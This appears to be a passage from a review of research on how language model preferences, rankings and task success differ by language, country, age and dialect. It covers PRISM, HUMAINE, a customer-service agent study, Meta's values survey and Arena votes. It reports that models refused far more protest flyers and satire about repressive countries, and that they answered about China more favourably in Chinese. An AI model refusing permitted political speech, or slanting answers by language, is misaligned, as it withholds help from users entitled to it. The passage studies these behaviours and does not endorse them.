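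A model can score low even when it has the knowledge. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 43% of the questions about Morocco when it had to write a short answer in English, but 85% when it could choose from four options. Multiple choice is easier, especially as the wrong options were answers from other countries, but the model probably knew more than its short answers showed. Automatic marking can also miss correct answers in languages with many word forms. When people checked one system's Persian answers, their score was 18 points higher than the marking program's.

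Neither study compared base models with tuned ones, so neither can show whether alignment widened these gaps. Ousidhoum and colleagues report that one team improved a model's answers about Ethiopia and Japan by letting it look up information, though this sometimes made its answers about the United States and the United Kingdom worse. The improvement suggests that missing knowledge is at least part of the problem.

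Safety behaviour is also less consistent in some languages and cultures than in others, according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) and *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025).

The language of a request can affect political answers too. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT replied in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers link the difference to state-coordinated media in the training data. UC San Diego Today's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* mentions similar patterns across 37 countries.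 If the researchers are right, the gap begins in pretraining, before raters compare answers.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) varied only the place each request concerned, not the user. The board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked ten commercial models for protest flyers and satirical poems about authorities in ten countries and territories. It sent every request in English from Australia. The models refused 34% of requests about places that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about the others. This suggests that critics of repressive governments get less help even when they live abroad, but does not show whether models treat users inside those countries differently.

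## What recruited users in different groups say about live models

Researchers recruit people, let them talk to working models and record their reactions. This can show what real people think of a model's answers, which experiments with invented users can't. PRISM and HUMAINE collected ratings and choices, which can reveal preference gaps. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) instead counted completed tasks, which can reveal a service gap.

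### How PRISM worked

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM between 22 November and 22 December 2023. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, filled in a survey about themselves, and 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community, culture or country disagree on. Up to four unnamed models, drawn at random, answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on the slider and kept talking to the highest-rated model.

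All participants came from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and all had to be fluent in English. The researchers ran separate studies in 33 countries so that Europeans wouldn't dominate, but Prolific had few suitable people in much of the world. Everyone who qualified in Africa lived in South Africa. The final sample included 338 people born in the United States, 292 in Britain, 118 in Africa (91 of them in South Africa) and 60 in Asia (four of them in China).

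The researchers told the models to keep answers to about 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. Many models exceeded this limit, and the average answer had 89 words. Across about 30,000 answers, each extra 100 characters was associated with a score 2.7 points higher, so models that exceeded the limit probably gained an advantage. Refusals were associated with a score 9 points lower. It is unclear how well ratings of such short answers predict what people think of the much longer ones chatbots often give.

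In the first of three case studies, Kirk and colleagues examined whether different people start different conversations. They sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion predicted which topic a person chose. About 11% of the links they tested were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Background therefore somewhat influences what people ask, but people with very different backgrounds also ask the same things. Fourteen participants opened with "Does God exist?", and half of them were religious.

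PRISM also contains 40 cases in which at least two people rated the same answer to the same message. Their scores differed by 35 points on average. When one person received identical answers from two or more models, the scores differed by only 6 points. Eight people rated the greeting "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. The topic can't explain these differences between people, though how they use the slider explains some of them. Because individuals disagree so much, detecting a difference between regions requires a large sample.

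### Model rankings by region

Kirk and colleagues' second case study ranked the models within different groups using Pairwise Rank Centrality. This method starts with any model, draws a random challenger, and switches to the challenger with a probability equal to its share of wins against the current model. It repeats this indefinitely, and each model's score is the share of time spent on it. If there were only two models and A won 60% of the comparisons, A would score 0.6. The researchers treated ratings within five points of each other as ties, and used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of each conversation type.

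Compared with its overall ranking, a small Llama 2 model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans.

These shifts are weaker evidence of regional preferences than they seem. They are the largest the researchers found. With 21 models and several regions, at least one model will move a long way by chance. The Asian sample is also tiny. PRISM participants rated about 20 opening answers each, so 60 people would supply fewer than 60 ratings per model. Even the random samples of 100 people described earlier did not clearly separate the top ten models. Ranking the models by the ratings of random groups of 60, as in the earlier baseline, would show how often at least one model falls seven places by chance.

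Rankings also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversations, while Claude 2 showed the reverse. Using equal numbers of each type partly corrects for this, although people in different regions could still bring up different controversies. Among the 14 models that also appeared on Chatbot Arena, OpenAI's did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, and Zephyr did better. The different participants could explain this, but so could the subjects or the short answers.

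### One group chooses for another

The third case study is closest to the central worry about preference tuning, that a few people's choices determine what everyone else gets. Ideally, researchers would tune separate models on different groups' feedback and test them on other groups. That was beyond the study's scope, so Kirk and colleagues took samples of participants and identified which existing model each sample rated highest on average. They then measured how well that model suited other participants, using those participants' average rating of it and how often they had chosen it when it was an option.

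They repeated this many times with random samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the US. Smaller samples more often picked a model that the population liked less. Samples of 100 men also tended to make worse choices for the population than samples of 100 people of all genders. The choices of 100 white participants seemed slightly better for the population as a whole than those of a representative sample, but worse for people who weren't white.

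The UK results were similar. The researchers caution that the samples may not represent each group well, and that a group may favour a model because it handles that group's topics better. The experiment compared groups only within each country and did not test what happens when Americans choose a model for Kenyans or Indians. It therefore provides evidence about sex, age and ethnicity in two rich countries, but not about culture.

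Whichever model the US sample used, participants chose it at most 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That is very likely true, but the 45% figure is a poor measure of it, because four options split the vote. Cohere's Command, the most successful model in PRISM, won 71% of its pairwise comparisons on average. If a model beats every rival 71% of the time, its odds against each are 0.71 to 0.29, or 2.45 to 1. Extending the Bradley-Terry formula to four options, with three equal rivals, gives

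$$\frac{2.45}{2.45+1+1+1}=0.45.$$

A model can be the clear favourite against every alternative and still win fewer than half of four-way choices. The figure also doesn't show that people have different tastes, because the best model would still lose often if everyone had the same taste but each model's answers varied in quality.

### Age differences in HUMAINE

HUMAINE has a much larger sample and newer models. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. The participants came from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and political allegiance. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, and then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four separate qualities, such as communication style. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall.

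The measure of disagreement was the average number of places, up or down, between a model's rank in a group and its overall rank. Models moved by 2.8 places on average across age groups, compared with 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

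Petrova and colleagues found many of the lower-ranked models statistically indistinguishable, and they give no margin of error for the 2.8 places. A rough calculation shows how much chance could contribute. If the models' average win rates ran evenly from 30% to 70%, neighbouring models would be 1.5 percentage points apart, and a move of 2.8 places would mean a change of only about 4 points. An age group with a third of the study's roughly 24,000 comparisons would have about 570 for each model, which gives a standard error of 2 points. Chance alone would then move a model by about one place on average, or by about two if the win rates ran from 40% to 60%.

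Chance should affect the ethnic and political rankings at least as much as the age rankings, because the ethnic and political groups are mostly smaller, yet models moved only about half as far in them. This suggests that a good part of the age effect is real. If the ranks come from the study's statistical model, though, the comparison isn't quite fair, because partial pooling removes more noise where groups differ little. Magistral Medium's fall is stronger evidence than the average because it occurred in both countries, although several models near it had overlapping scores. Age probably affects which chatbot people prefer, but by less than the figure of 2.8 places implies.

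HUMAINE shows which models each age group prefers to others. A group could rank the models differently and be just as happy with them, so the rankings also don't show that current models serve older people worse. Older people did find the models harder to tell apart, declaring a tie in 12.5% of overall comparisons, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group. On reasoning and task performance, the figures were 39% and 32%.

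On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, probably because most conversations gave people little to judge. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking, and the most common subjects were health, sport and technology. People asking about a football result have no particular reason to trust one model more than another. HUMAINE therefore provides little evidence about whether groups disagree on safety, where cultural differences might matter most. PRISM steered people towards contested subjects but had far fewer participants.

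Petrova, Gordon and Blindow all work for Prolific, which sells access to the kind of participants the study uses. Their conclusion that unrepresentative samples mislead developers is good for the company's business. This is no reason to dismiss the results. The team released the data, so outside researchers can calculate the missing margins of error.

Prolific continues to update the leaderboard. In a later update with nearly 27,000 evaluators, it ranked Gemini 3 Pro first among 29 models and reported that age was still the largest source of disagreement. That ranking is also out of date now. The age result doesn't independently confirm the earlier finding, because most of the evaluators had probably taken part in the original study.

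### Real customers and an AI agent

A person can like an answer that doesn't solve their problem, so it helps to measure results directly. Seshadri and colleagues had people complete shopping tasks with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, acting as a customer service agent. The tasks came from τ-Bench, a standard test of such agents. In one, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The agent can look up and change orders in a database. A task succeeds only if the database ends up exactly right and the agent has given the customer all the required information.

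The researchers selected 18 tasks of varying difficulty and gave each participant four of them. In the US, they recruited three age groups each of white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect many Black Americans speak. In India, Kenya and Nigeria, they recruited only people aged 18 to 34. Each group had about 40 people, except the oldest AAVE group, which had 22. The table shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded.

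| Group | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2 | 52.2 | 52.1 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0 | 39.9 | 33.4 |
| India | 46.2 | – | – |
| Kenya | 43.5 | – | – |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | – | – |

The gap between the two American groups grows with age, from 8 points among the youngest to 12 in the middle group and 19 among the oldest. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for the other group. Among the oldest they were about 3.5 times as high. Both results are statistically significant, but with so few people, the 19-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way.

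The cause is also uncertain. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with real users and attributed 62% of the failures to the user alone and 24% to the agent alone. Participants were following written instructions, not shopping for themselves. A participant who misread the instructions and asked for the wrong lamp would fail the task, whereas a real customer knows which lamp they want. The published breakdown doesn't separate the dialect groups, so it can't show whether GPT-4o understood AAVE speakers less well or those speakers departed from the instructions more often.

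The agent took the right kind of action but got the details wrong in 39% of tasks with AAVE speakers, compared with 25% with speakers of Standard American English. A misunderstanding by either side could produce such an error. The conversations were otherwise similar, with about 15 turns and 12 to 13 words per user turn in both groups. Participants reported their everyday dialect, but they may have used more standard English when typing to a shop assistant. The study also can't separate the effects of dialect and race, because all the AAVE speakers were Black and all the others were white.

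### Simulated users miss these gaps

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so tests like τ-Bench normally use a second language model to simulate the customer. Seshadri and colleagues checked whether this gives the same results as using real people. They ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer and grouped the tasks by success rate. They then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the selected tasks averaged 50% with simulated users.

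Real American users succeeded 45.2% of the time, which looks like a close match. But the average conceals large errors in both directions. On tasks that always failed with a simulated customer, real people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, they managed only 39.0%. To summarise such errors, the researchers calculated

$$\text{error}=\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,|h_i-s_i|,$$

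where $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. In the youngest age group it was 13.0 and 18.9 for the two American groups, 18.9 for Indians, 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans.

Some of this error would appear even if simulated users behaved exactly like people. A task that fails five times in a row may still have a 10% or 15% chance of success, so a second round of simulation would also produce less extreme results than the first. A group of 40 people has about 27 conversations at each difficulty level, which adds around 5 points of error by chance. The differences between India, Nigeria and Kenya are therefore too small to interpret. The larger error for AAVE speakers is more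 reliable, but it mostly reflects their lower success rate, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated users.

Standard simulated customers have no age or dialect and produce one success rate for everyone, so a developer who tests only with them cannot discover a 12-point or 19-point gap. Seshadri and colleagues gave each simulated customer a typical first name and a home city in India, Kenya or Nigeria. The error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. The simulated customers' success rates were 55.6%, 51.1% and 47.8% respectively, all higher than those of the real users. The researchers didn't simulate older people or AAVE speakers this way, so it is unknown whether a more detailed prompt could reproduce the American gaps.

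Simulated customers also behave differently from real ones. They used polite phrases in 39% of their turns, about twice as often as people did, and asked about twice as many questions. The agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, GPT-4o as the agent succeeded 67% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This nine-point difference is about as large as the gap between the two groups of young Americans.

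### Is age a stronger divide than country?

The largest of the three studies found its biggest differences between age groups, and the only one to compare task success across countries found no significant differences. These results don't show that age matters more than country, mainly because none of the three studies tested country properly.

HUMAINE covers only the US and the UK, which share a language and much of their culture. Its statistical model does not adjust for country. Some national differences may appear as political ones, since some political groups, such as Reform UK supporters and Republicans, come from only one of the two countries. Among people aged 55 and over, Magistral Medium's rank differed by five places between the US and the UK, which hints that country could matter, although chance may explain some of the difference.

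PRISM covers far more countries, but its regional samples are too small for reliable rankings. Its seven-place shifts also can't be compared with HUMAINE's 2.8, because PRISM's figure is the largest movement of any model and HUMAINE's is an average over all models.

Seshadri and colleagues recruited too few people to reliably detect a moderate difference between countries, even one large enough to matter to Kenyan customers. Young speakers of Standard American English succeeded 5.7 points more often than young Kenyans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a study would need about 1,200 conversations in each country, or 300 people doing four tasks each. Their study had about 40 people per country.

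The age results are also inconsistent. Success rose slightly with age among speakers of Standard American English and fell only among AAVE speakers. If age were a general barrier to using these systems, success should have fallen in both groups. The two studies also measured different things, so age could affect which chatbot people prefer without affecting whether they can get a refund.

All three studies worked in English and recruited most or all of their participants through Prolific. Seshadri and colleagues had to find their Nigerian participants through personal referrals because the platform had too few. All three studies leave out people who speak no English, and PRISM and HUMAINE also leave out people who have never joined an online research panel. Recruiting more people in the same way would not reach these groups, who may differ most from the people whose preferences developers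 already record.

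## The five-country study of preferences and model answers

Recruiting more varied raters achieves little if they all have to choose between similar answers. A team at Meta led by Lily Hong Zhang and Smitha Milli examined this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, published in 2025 and revised in February 2026. They surveyed 15,000 people about answers that express different values, compared the results with the answers that 21 models usually give, and tested a way to give raters a wider choice.

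### Two dimensions of values

The values come from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel looked for questions whose answers tend to vary together and found two main dimensions.

The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give more weight to reason and individual choice. The second dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values emphasise personal autonomy, tolerance and a say in public decisions.

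The Meta team wrote 60 everyday requests. For each one, they prompted Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open models, to write short answers reflecting different perspectives on one dimension. They then picked three by hand, one for each end of the dimension and one balanced. The fourth option was the model's default answer, written without any instruction about values. About 70% of the requests used one of the two dimensions above, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism. The table summarises two examples.

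| Request | One end | Balanced | Other end | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A three-day itinerary for New York | Survival: see famous landmarks, eat at well-known restaurants, avoid unfamiliar areas | Landmarks, varied neighbourhoods and some free time | Self-expression: art museums, underground music, unusual boutiques | A day-by-day plan of landmarks, museums and neighbourhoods |
| How mitochondria came to be in human cells | Traditional: a sacred union that shows a divine hand in nature | Evolution adapted them to life inside the cell | Secular-rational: early cells engulfed bacteria about 1.5 billion years ago | Early cells engulfed bacteria, and both benefited |

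The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Each person saw 20 of the requests and chose one of the four answers to each. Professional translators translated the texts into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and half of the Indian respondents used English.

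### What people chose

The researchers scored each secular-rational or self-expression choice 1, each balanced choice 0.5, and each traditional or survival choice 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average over their choices. In every country, scores clustered around the middle but varied widely, with many people towards each of the four corners.

People's preferences were similar across the five countries. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain a good deal of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, but not in this study. The researchers suggest this is because their requests were everyday and non-political, whereas the survey questions covered matters such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. If they are right, a country's position in the World Values Survey does little to predict what its people want from a chatbot in everyday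 tasks such as planning a trip.

The main analysis excludes responses where people chose the default answer, which was often the most popular option. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Choosing at random would give 25%. The researchers excluded these responses because the default answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so respondents often had two options at that end and only one at the other.

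This is a reasonable concern, but leaving out the default answers has a large effect on individual scores. If someone picks a secular-rational default answer to six requests and the traditional answer to a seventh, the main analysis gives that person 0, the most traditional score possible. Counting each default as 1 would give 0.86. When the researchers included the default answers, scores shifted towards self-expression, although many people in each country still leaned towards survival values. Scores on the traditional to secular-rational dimension remained balanced.

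People may also have chosen the default answer for reasons unrelated to values. For a question about how to change a flat tyre, only the default answer gave the steps. For a request to summarise the 2023 Women's World Cup, only the default answer named the winner.

The difference between the US and India is the clearest sign of a preference gap between countries in this survey. With about 60,000 choices per country, chance can't explain it. Random clicking would pull the Indian figure towards 25%, but it would explain the whole difference only if about 70% of Indian respondents clicked at random and the rest chose as Americans did. Translation quality could also have contributed.

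### Twenty-one models in one corner

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no instructions about values. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced answer that people had seen, and judged which was more secular-rational or more oriented to self-expression. It made each comparison twice, once with the answers in each order. On the hand-picked answers, its judgements matched the researchers' labels 80% to 84% of the time for the traditional to secular-rational dimension and 88% to 91% for the self-expression dimension, depending on the language.

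In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the corner that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. Errors by the judge probably don't explain this, because random errors would move scores towards the middle. The label "secular-rational" can be misleading, though, because it often applied to plain factual answers that a religious person may also want, such as the default explanation of how a computer works.

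The models' scores covered only 41% of people's scores. The researchers counted a person as covered if their score on each of the two dimensions was at least as high as the models' lowest score on that dimension. For example, if the models' lowest scores were 0.5 and 0.6, a person with 0.7 and 0.8 would be covered, but a person with 0.9 and 0.4 would not. The 41% appears to refer to the American respondents, whose scores the researchers plotted beside the models' English scores.

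The 41% figure is weak evidence that models fail the other 59% of people. Each person saw about seven requests per dimension, and after the default choices are removed, an American's score rests on about three. A model's score is an average over all the requests for that dimension, perhaps 20. People's scores would therefore vary much more than models' scores even if everyone chose at random. A person who chose at random three times from the hand-picked answers would score 0.5 or above 63% of the time on one dimension, and 40% of the time on both. If the lowest model scores were about 0.5, random choice alone would give a figure close to 41%.

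People surely did not choose entirely at random, but the requests may not have engaged their values much. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that ratings of routine factual content often carry no information about values. A stronger test would check whether people who pick traditional answers for half of the requests also tend to pick them for the other half.

The models showed the same leaning in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the small Llama 3.1 8B stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi. An Indian user may therefore get answers that reflect different values in Hindi than in English. The judge was about as accurate in Hindi as in English, so its errors probably don't explain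 the shift. But the Hindi answer about Wikipedia was also simpler, so the model's weaker Hindi may partly explain it.

All 21 models are now well behind the best ones, and newer models may not cluster in the same way.

### Why more raters would not help

The leaning in models' answers matters for training because models usually write the candidate answers that raters compare. Take the researchers' example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. Suppose a model produces four candidates, $a_1$ to $a_4$, and all of them are secular. A religious rater has to pick one anyway, perhaps the warmest. If the rater picks $a_1$, the choice gives three pairs for training, and their contribution to the Bradley-Terry loss is

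$$-\log\sigma\big(r(a_1)-r(a_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(a_1)-r(a_3)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(a_1)-r(a_4)\big).$$

This expression does not include the score of a religious answer, so the choice cannot directly raise or lower it. Ten thousand more religious raters would only add more terms that leave it out. The reward model would still give a religious answer a score, but it would have to extrapolate from other examples. The data would also look like evidence that religious raters are content with secular answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, makes the broader point that people can't select viewpoints missing from the candidates.

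The models do occasionally express the missing values. When the researchers sampled four answers at a time from each model, on average 15% of the sets included at least one answer with traditional values, and 30% included at least one with survival values. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not reliably make these values more common, since a model can express the same values in different words.

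Longer lists of candidates would not be practical either. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would have to be about 4% for 15% of four-answer sets to include a traditional answer. Raters would then have to read about 23 answers per request for 60% of the sets to include one.

### Asking one model for four different answers

The models can express other values when prompted, so the researchers had one model write all four answers together instead of sampling them independently. The instruction was "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction did not name any particular values, coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%.

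To test whether this improves training, the researchers used the opening requests from PRISM with three sets of candidates: four independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four deliberately varied answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They had GPT-4o, rather than human raters, always choose the answer closest to one of the four values. They then tried four ways of steering two Llama models towards that value: putting ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers and learns from those that score above the group's average. Both DPO and GRPO started from the fine-tuned model.

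The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o judged that the steered Llama 3.3 70B expressed the chosen value more than the original model did. A result of 50 means no change. The first number in each cell is for PRISM's original answers and the second is for the varied ones.

| Method | Traditional | Secular-rational | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 51.6 → 58.5 | 50.4 → 56.2 | 52.3 → 53.0 | 56.2 → 86.2 |
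| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1 → 70.8 | 50.6 → 55.3 | 60.0 → 78.4 | 53.6 → 70.3 |
| DPO | 52.9 → 81.6 | 51.9 → 64.0 | 60.0 → 85.2 | 61.5 → 87.1 |
| GRPO | 58.9 → 79.4 | 50.0 → 54.6 | 62.2 → 88.4 | 50.1 → 63.7 |

Varied answers from one model worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models in every comparison. The gains were smallest for secular-rational values, probably because the original model already leaned that way. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B showed similar gains except in one case. For survival values, putting varied examples in the prompt gave 42.8%, compared with 49.4% for PRISM's original answers.

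The researchers conclude that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from ordinary candidates. This is somewhat too strong, because the three training methods reached 60% to 62% for survival values with PRISM's original answers. The comparison for GRPO is also not quite fair. Models trained on ordinary candidates tended to collapse into refusals, so the researchers often gave them a heavier penalty for moving away from their starting point, which would itself keep the result closer to 50%. For survival values, the penalty weight was 0.4 with PRISM's original answers and 0.05 with the varied ones. DPO used the same penalty for every set of candidates, so it provides cleaner evidence, and its gains were just as clear.

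GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results. Its mistakes therefore don't spoil the comparison between sets of candidates. But a model could have scored well by learning what GPT-4o associates with a value rather than what people who hold that value want.

### Does deliberate variety produce stereotypes?

The win rates don't measure whether the answers became more useful or more accurate. After GRPO training for traditional values, the small Llama model began its advice on a sustainable garden with "For the Traditionalist" and recommended heirloom vegetables, natural materials and pride in the past. This opening makes the value easy for GPT-4o to recognise, but few people with traditional values would want a chatbot to address them that way. After DPO training for secular-rational values on varied answers, the same model dismissed the idea that organic food is healthier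 as a "myth", whereas after the same training on ordinary answers it set out arguments on both sides.

The survey has a similar problem. The traditional answer about mitochondria credits "the divine hand that guides the intricate workings of nature". A religious biology student may well prefer the ordinary explanation, but the survey would count that choice as a preference for secular-rational values. A language model wrote the traditional answer, so it reflects how the model portrays a traditional person.

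These are single examples and can't show how common the problem is. Answers written by people who hold the values would be a good comparison. Some could come from the Meta team's exploratory study before the survey, in which about 200 people per country wrote the answers they would like to receive. Raters could then choose between the human and model answers without knowing which was which.

### The Community Alignment dataset

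The Meta team used varied sampling to collect real preferences and released them as Community Alignment. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, 66% of them in languages other than English. Older accounts give a smaller total because the 2025 workshop version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which reported almost 200,000, came before a second round of collection that autumn.

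Raters chose among four answers at each turn of a conversation. For the opening request, three answers were deliberately varied and the fourth was the default, while in later turns all four were varied. The model was now also told not to open with phrases such as "From Y perspective", which should reduce the labelling seen in the experiments but may not reduce the stereotypes behind it.

Researchers can study disagreement more directly with this dataset than with PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, and the median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. For 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice in writing. These explanations could help researchers tell whether someone picked an answer for its values or its clarity.

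The raters were less representative than the survey respondents. In India, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. Only 8% of American raters and 15% of Indian ones had no education beyond secondary school. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that many needed help by video call. The researchers offer a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education. Every rater needed some English, even those who rated answers in Hindi, because the instructions and written explanations were in English.

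The choice of topics also limits what the data can show about values. The researchers excluded politics, health, human rights and some other subjects from the 1,146 requests they prepared. Raters could bring up these topics in their own requests, but then different people would usually judge different answers.

An outside test of the dataset had mixed results. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used DPO to tune Llama 3.1 8B separately on the Indian and Brazilian parts of Community Alignment. They then compared each model's answers to 900 dilemmas with the matching country's profile in GLOBE, a study of cultural differences based on surveys of managers. Training on the Indian data brought the model moderately closer to India's profile, but training on the Brazilian data brought no improvement, even though there was more of it.

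Agarwal and colleagues argue that Community Alignment mostly records preferences between generic assistant answers rather than the cultural values behind them. They were testing it as a rival to their own dataset and measured something it was not mainly built for. The Meta survey found wide variation within countries and little between them, so preferences about everyday answers may contain little information about a national average.

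## Votes and usage records from public chat services

People on public chat services ask their own questions and judge the answers for their own reasons, so records from these services may be closer to everyday use than judgements that recruited raters make at a researcher's request. The records also cover many more languages than most studies with recruited raters. Their main weakness is that they contain almost no information about the users.

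### What Arena records

The best-known source is Arena. A visitor types a request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. Arena then reveals the models' names.

A public dataset released in 2025 contains about 136,000 votes from April to July of that year. Each record includes the request, the two answers, the vote, the time, the language and the type of task. The records do not include the voter's country, age or identity, so researchers cannot tell whether 50 votes came from 50 people or from one.

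Language is therefore the only clue to where a voter comes from, so Arena votes can show how preferences differ between languages but provide little evidence of how they differ between countries.

### Rankings by language

Moondra and colleagues used this release to rank 52 models with the Bradley-Terry method, based on 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties, in 116 languages. They then ranked the models separately for each language, language family and type of task. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average across language families. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

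They conclude that the overall ranking is largely misleading, partly because the top 50 models are nearly tied, with win probabilities of at most 53%. They base this figure on a 50-point gap on Arena's live leaderboard, not on the votes they analysed, and they seem to have miscalculated it. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so a 50-point lead means a win probability of 57%. In their own ranking, the first model has 1,144 points and the 50th has 876, so the first would win about 82% of the time, and the overall ranking does separate strong models from weak ones.

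They also argue that most votes cancel out, because a vote for one model over another is often matched by a vote the other way. The cancelled share is "nearly two-thirds" in the abstract and 72.28% in the main text, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The second figure is safer to use because it is more precise and comes with a definition.

Both figures correspond to win rates that are normal for Arena. If one model beats another by 64 votes to 36, the 36 votes for the loser cancel 36 of the winner's, so 72 of the 100 votes cancel. If the more popular model in each pair wins a share $p$ of the votes, the cancelled share is $2(1-p)$. A figure of 72.28% therefore means that the more popular model won 64% of the votes on average, and two-thirds would mean 67%. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that the higher-rated model won 66.7% of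 decisive votes in an earlier release. Such splits do not necessarily mean that groups have different tastes.

### Does language explain the disagreement?

Moondra and colleagues argue that language explains much of it. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was about a hundred times larger in the rankings by language than in the overall ranking. The rankings by language also gave higher probabilities to the votes people cast.

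Small groups could produce both results. In the smallest groups, each model appears in only about two comparisons. If a model won both, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when its score is infinite, and in practice the software stops at a very large number. The scores in the overall ranking span 277 points. A span a hundred times larger would mean the best model beats the worst at odds of about 10<sup>69</sup> to 1, which can't describe any real preference.

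They also fitted rankings to random groups of votes, and those scores were much closer together. That would answer the objection if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper doesn't state their size. Rankings by type of task also had a small spread, but there were only ten types, so those groups were probably large. The wider spread across languages could therefore reflect language or just the number of votes.

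One of their results suggests that language matters less than they claim. English is by far the most common language on Arena, so it influences the overall ranking most. If speakers of other languages had very different preferences, the overall ranking should predict votes in rarer languages less well. But among languages with at least 100 votes, it was about as accurate for the rarer ones as for the more common ones.

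Khalaf and colleagues compared votes in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese on pairs of models drawn from a set of 23. They report "reversal rates" of 42% to 47% for the five most contested pairs. In the most contested pair, English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while speakers of the other three languages preferred Gemini.

The reversal rate is easy to misread. The published figures match the probability that two randomly drawn votes come from languages with opposite majorities. For the top pair, 54 of the 86 votes were in English, so the rate is

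$$2\times\frac{54}{86}\times\frac{32}{86}=47\%.$$

This depends on how many votes each side has, not on how strongly people disagree. Only five of the 86 votes were in Chinese, and a 3–2 result would count as much as a unanimous one. The five pairs are also the most extreme of 253. Even if speakers of all four languages liked two models equally, English would differ from the other three languages by chance in about one case in eight. Four of the five pairs show this pattern, so they are weak evidence that English speakers have different tastes.

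### Using several rankings or models

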